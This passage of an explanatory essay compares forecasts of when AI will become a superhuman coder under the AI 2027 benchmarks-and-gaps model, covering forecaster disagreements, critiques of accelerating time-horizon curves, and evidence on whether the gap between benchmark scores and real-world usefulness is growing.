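| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
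| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialized knowledge | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model draws a value from each range and adds the values, repeating this thousands of times. The typical total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians because the ranges have long upper tails. Sums of the medians still show where the forecasters disagree.

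### Where the months come from

Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for task length and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. Lifland and FutureSearch nearly agree on those two gaps, with totals of 24.9 and 26.2 months. Their totals for the other five are 17.6 and 48.4 months, so almost all of the 32-month difference between them comes from the gaps with the least evidence.

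The estimate for working without ready-made feedback relied heavily on judgment. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and the best results came from making many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one. Lifland guessed that losing this advantage would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. Lifland also guessed that this was only 5% to 50% of the way to work that is truly hard to evaluate, and that 10% to 50% of the resulting gap would remain after the earlier milestones.

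Lifland then asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the guesses, and it gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months. If 5% to 50% means multiplying by 2 to 20, and the three guesses are independent, that range is correct and the median is 6 months. But the result is no better founded than the three guesses behind it.

Jurkovic used some data to estimate the same gap. On RE-Bench, keeping the best of many attempts seemed to be worth 4 to 8 months of progress. Jurkovic took this to be about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months, or 6 to 12 assuming that the earlier milestones would close half of it. Jurkovic also compared tidy and messy tasks in METR's suite and found that success on the messy ones lagged by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. Jurkovic's final median was 3 months, lower than all these figures, partly because training on easily checked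 tasks might carry over to other work.

FutureSearch chose 18.3 months from similar evidence. Its forecasters noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so the agents depended far more on feedback. They also expected real projects to involve dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing. They thought the other forecasters had too little data to assume such quick progress on large codebases, and that training AI systems for such complex work might require large amounts of artificial data that would be hard to produce.

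The data available in April 2025 could not show whether 3 months or 18 was closer. Readers can see this only because the forecasters published their reasons and ranges.

### Adding up the months and speeding up the research

The sums are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, but the model assumes that AI will speed up research along the way. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times, with a range of 2 to 20. The model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so making algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

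In a simplified version, progress starts 10% faster than in 2024 and accelerates exponentially with the share of the gap crossed until it reaches the final rate. Lifland's 42.5 months then shrink as follows.

| Effect of a superhuman coder on algorithmic progress | Final overall rate | Time to cross the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as fast | 1.75 | 31 months |
| 8.5 times as fast | 4.75 | 20 months |
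| 40 times as fast | 20.5 | 13 months |

If RE-Bench saturated in late 2026, adding 20 months would give a date of mid-2028, close to the median of December 2028 from Lifland's full simulation. With no speed-up, the date would be in 2030. The evidence on whether AI has begun to accelerate research is stronger now than it was in April 2025, but the speed-up factors were estimates for a system that did not exist.

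The model also subtracts up to about six months, because a company may have a capable system before it releases one. Its results in April 2025 were:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range | Median after considering other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

The last column allows for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy. For all three, the adjusted median is later than the model's own.

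AI 2027 depicts a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, which the forecasters described as one of the most likely years in every version of the model. But even one of the most likely years can have a low probability when the range extends past 2050, and 2027 was well before the median in two of the three sets of forecasts.

### Revisions, criticism and a new model

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added eight months. The new 80% range was February 2026 to 2095. AI systems had hardly changed in the month between the two versions, so most of the 15-month shift came from changes to the model's structure.

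In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal published a critique whose main targets included an assumption about time horizons used in both this model and a simpler one from the same forecast. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

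The table shows the effect, starting from the 15-minute horizon (at 80% reliability) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in early 2025.

| Starting horizon and target | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds to ten working years | 100 months | 41 months |

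On the accelerating curve, starting from a horizon 60 times shorter delays the date by only about four months. This forecast barely depends on how capable today's systems are, so it is not really an extrapolation of their progress. titotal argued that the evidence for this curve was too weak to give it so much influence.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the possibility of an accelerating curve. Lifland and Jurkovic argue that the skills needed for a one-month task are mostly enough for a two-month task, whereas going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task may require new ones. Horizons had also grown faster since 2024. According to the forecast's appendix, anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assume a lower chance that the acceleration has already begun. The May revision built this in by making acceleration more likely as horizons lengthen.

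That is a fair answer to the 15-second example, but it makes the date also depend on a judgment about when the acceleration starts. The criticism also weakens the simpler model more than the benchmarks-and-gaps model, in which task length is only one of seven gaps. The less-documented gaps, on which FutureSearch disagreed most, would remain even if everyone accepted the same curve.

The simpler model accounts for the second gap by raising the threshold. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but about ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier. This 20-fold increase adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland's 80% range for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. At the same pace, going from the low end to the high end would take more than five years.

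In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with one called the AI Futures Model. It extrapolates time horizons to the level at which AI could take over all of a company's coding, and models the growth of computing power, research labor and automation together. Its forecast for full automation of coding was several years later than those of the April 2025 models, largely because it included a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point.

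The new model is easier to compare with data because METR keeps publishing time horizons. But the required horizon still has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, so the second gap is now covered by one uncertain number instead of seven.

The group has since moved its expected dates earlier again. In his forecast for 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds to the full automation of AI research, a higher bar than automating coding.

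### Whether the second gap is growing

How much the second gap shifts a date depends on whether the gap stays the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 50 minutes as measured by the tests and 8 minutes as judged by the maintainers. Suppose the target is a working month, or 167 hours, and the horizon measured by tests doubles every four months.

| Doubling time under human review | Tests reach a working month in | Human review reaches it in | Delay |
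|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 31 months | 41 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 31 months | 62 months | 31 months |

If both horizons grow at the same rate, the second gap adds a fixed delay of about 11 months to every date. If the horizon under human review grows more slowly, the delay is longer for more distant targets.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their CRUX project gives AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the best agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues still expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will.

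Recent events support the idea that ease of checking matters more than difficulty. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a computer could check line by line, came in the same month that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its ordinary work. By April 2025, Lifland had repeatedly seen faster progress than expected on easily checked tasks, with less effect on real work.

That establishes a large gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. In METR's study of code changes, scores under human review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it went the other way. For time horizons, the interval for the difference in doubling times was so wide that METR drew no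 conclusion from it. The slower progress on real tasks inside OpenAI suggests that the gap is growing, but that record covers only a few months.

Revenue growth is the best evidence against the view that AI's usefulness is falling further behind its test scores. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, doubling roughly every five months. That is about as fast as time horizons have grown since 2023. Customers would have less reason to increase their spending this quickly if the gap between test scores and usefulness were widening.

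Revenue is an indirect measure, though. It can grow because more people use AI for the same things, and some customers are paying to experiment. Customers also pay for help that falls well short of automation. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write, and correcting an AI draft takes four. The company saves six hours and will gladly pay for the draft, even though the AI has failed the task by Epoch AI's standard. Revenue can therefore grow rapidly while AI continues to fail at unsupervised work.

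For a forecast of when AI will make programmers more productive, revenue and trials like METR's are more relevant than whether an agent can finish a project alone. Working alone matters more for a forecast of the superhuman coder. Thirty agents for every engineer, each working 30 times as fast as a person, would produce as much code as 900 engineers. Nobody could review that much code line by line, so the agents would have to work without the human corrections that make today's drafts worth paying for.
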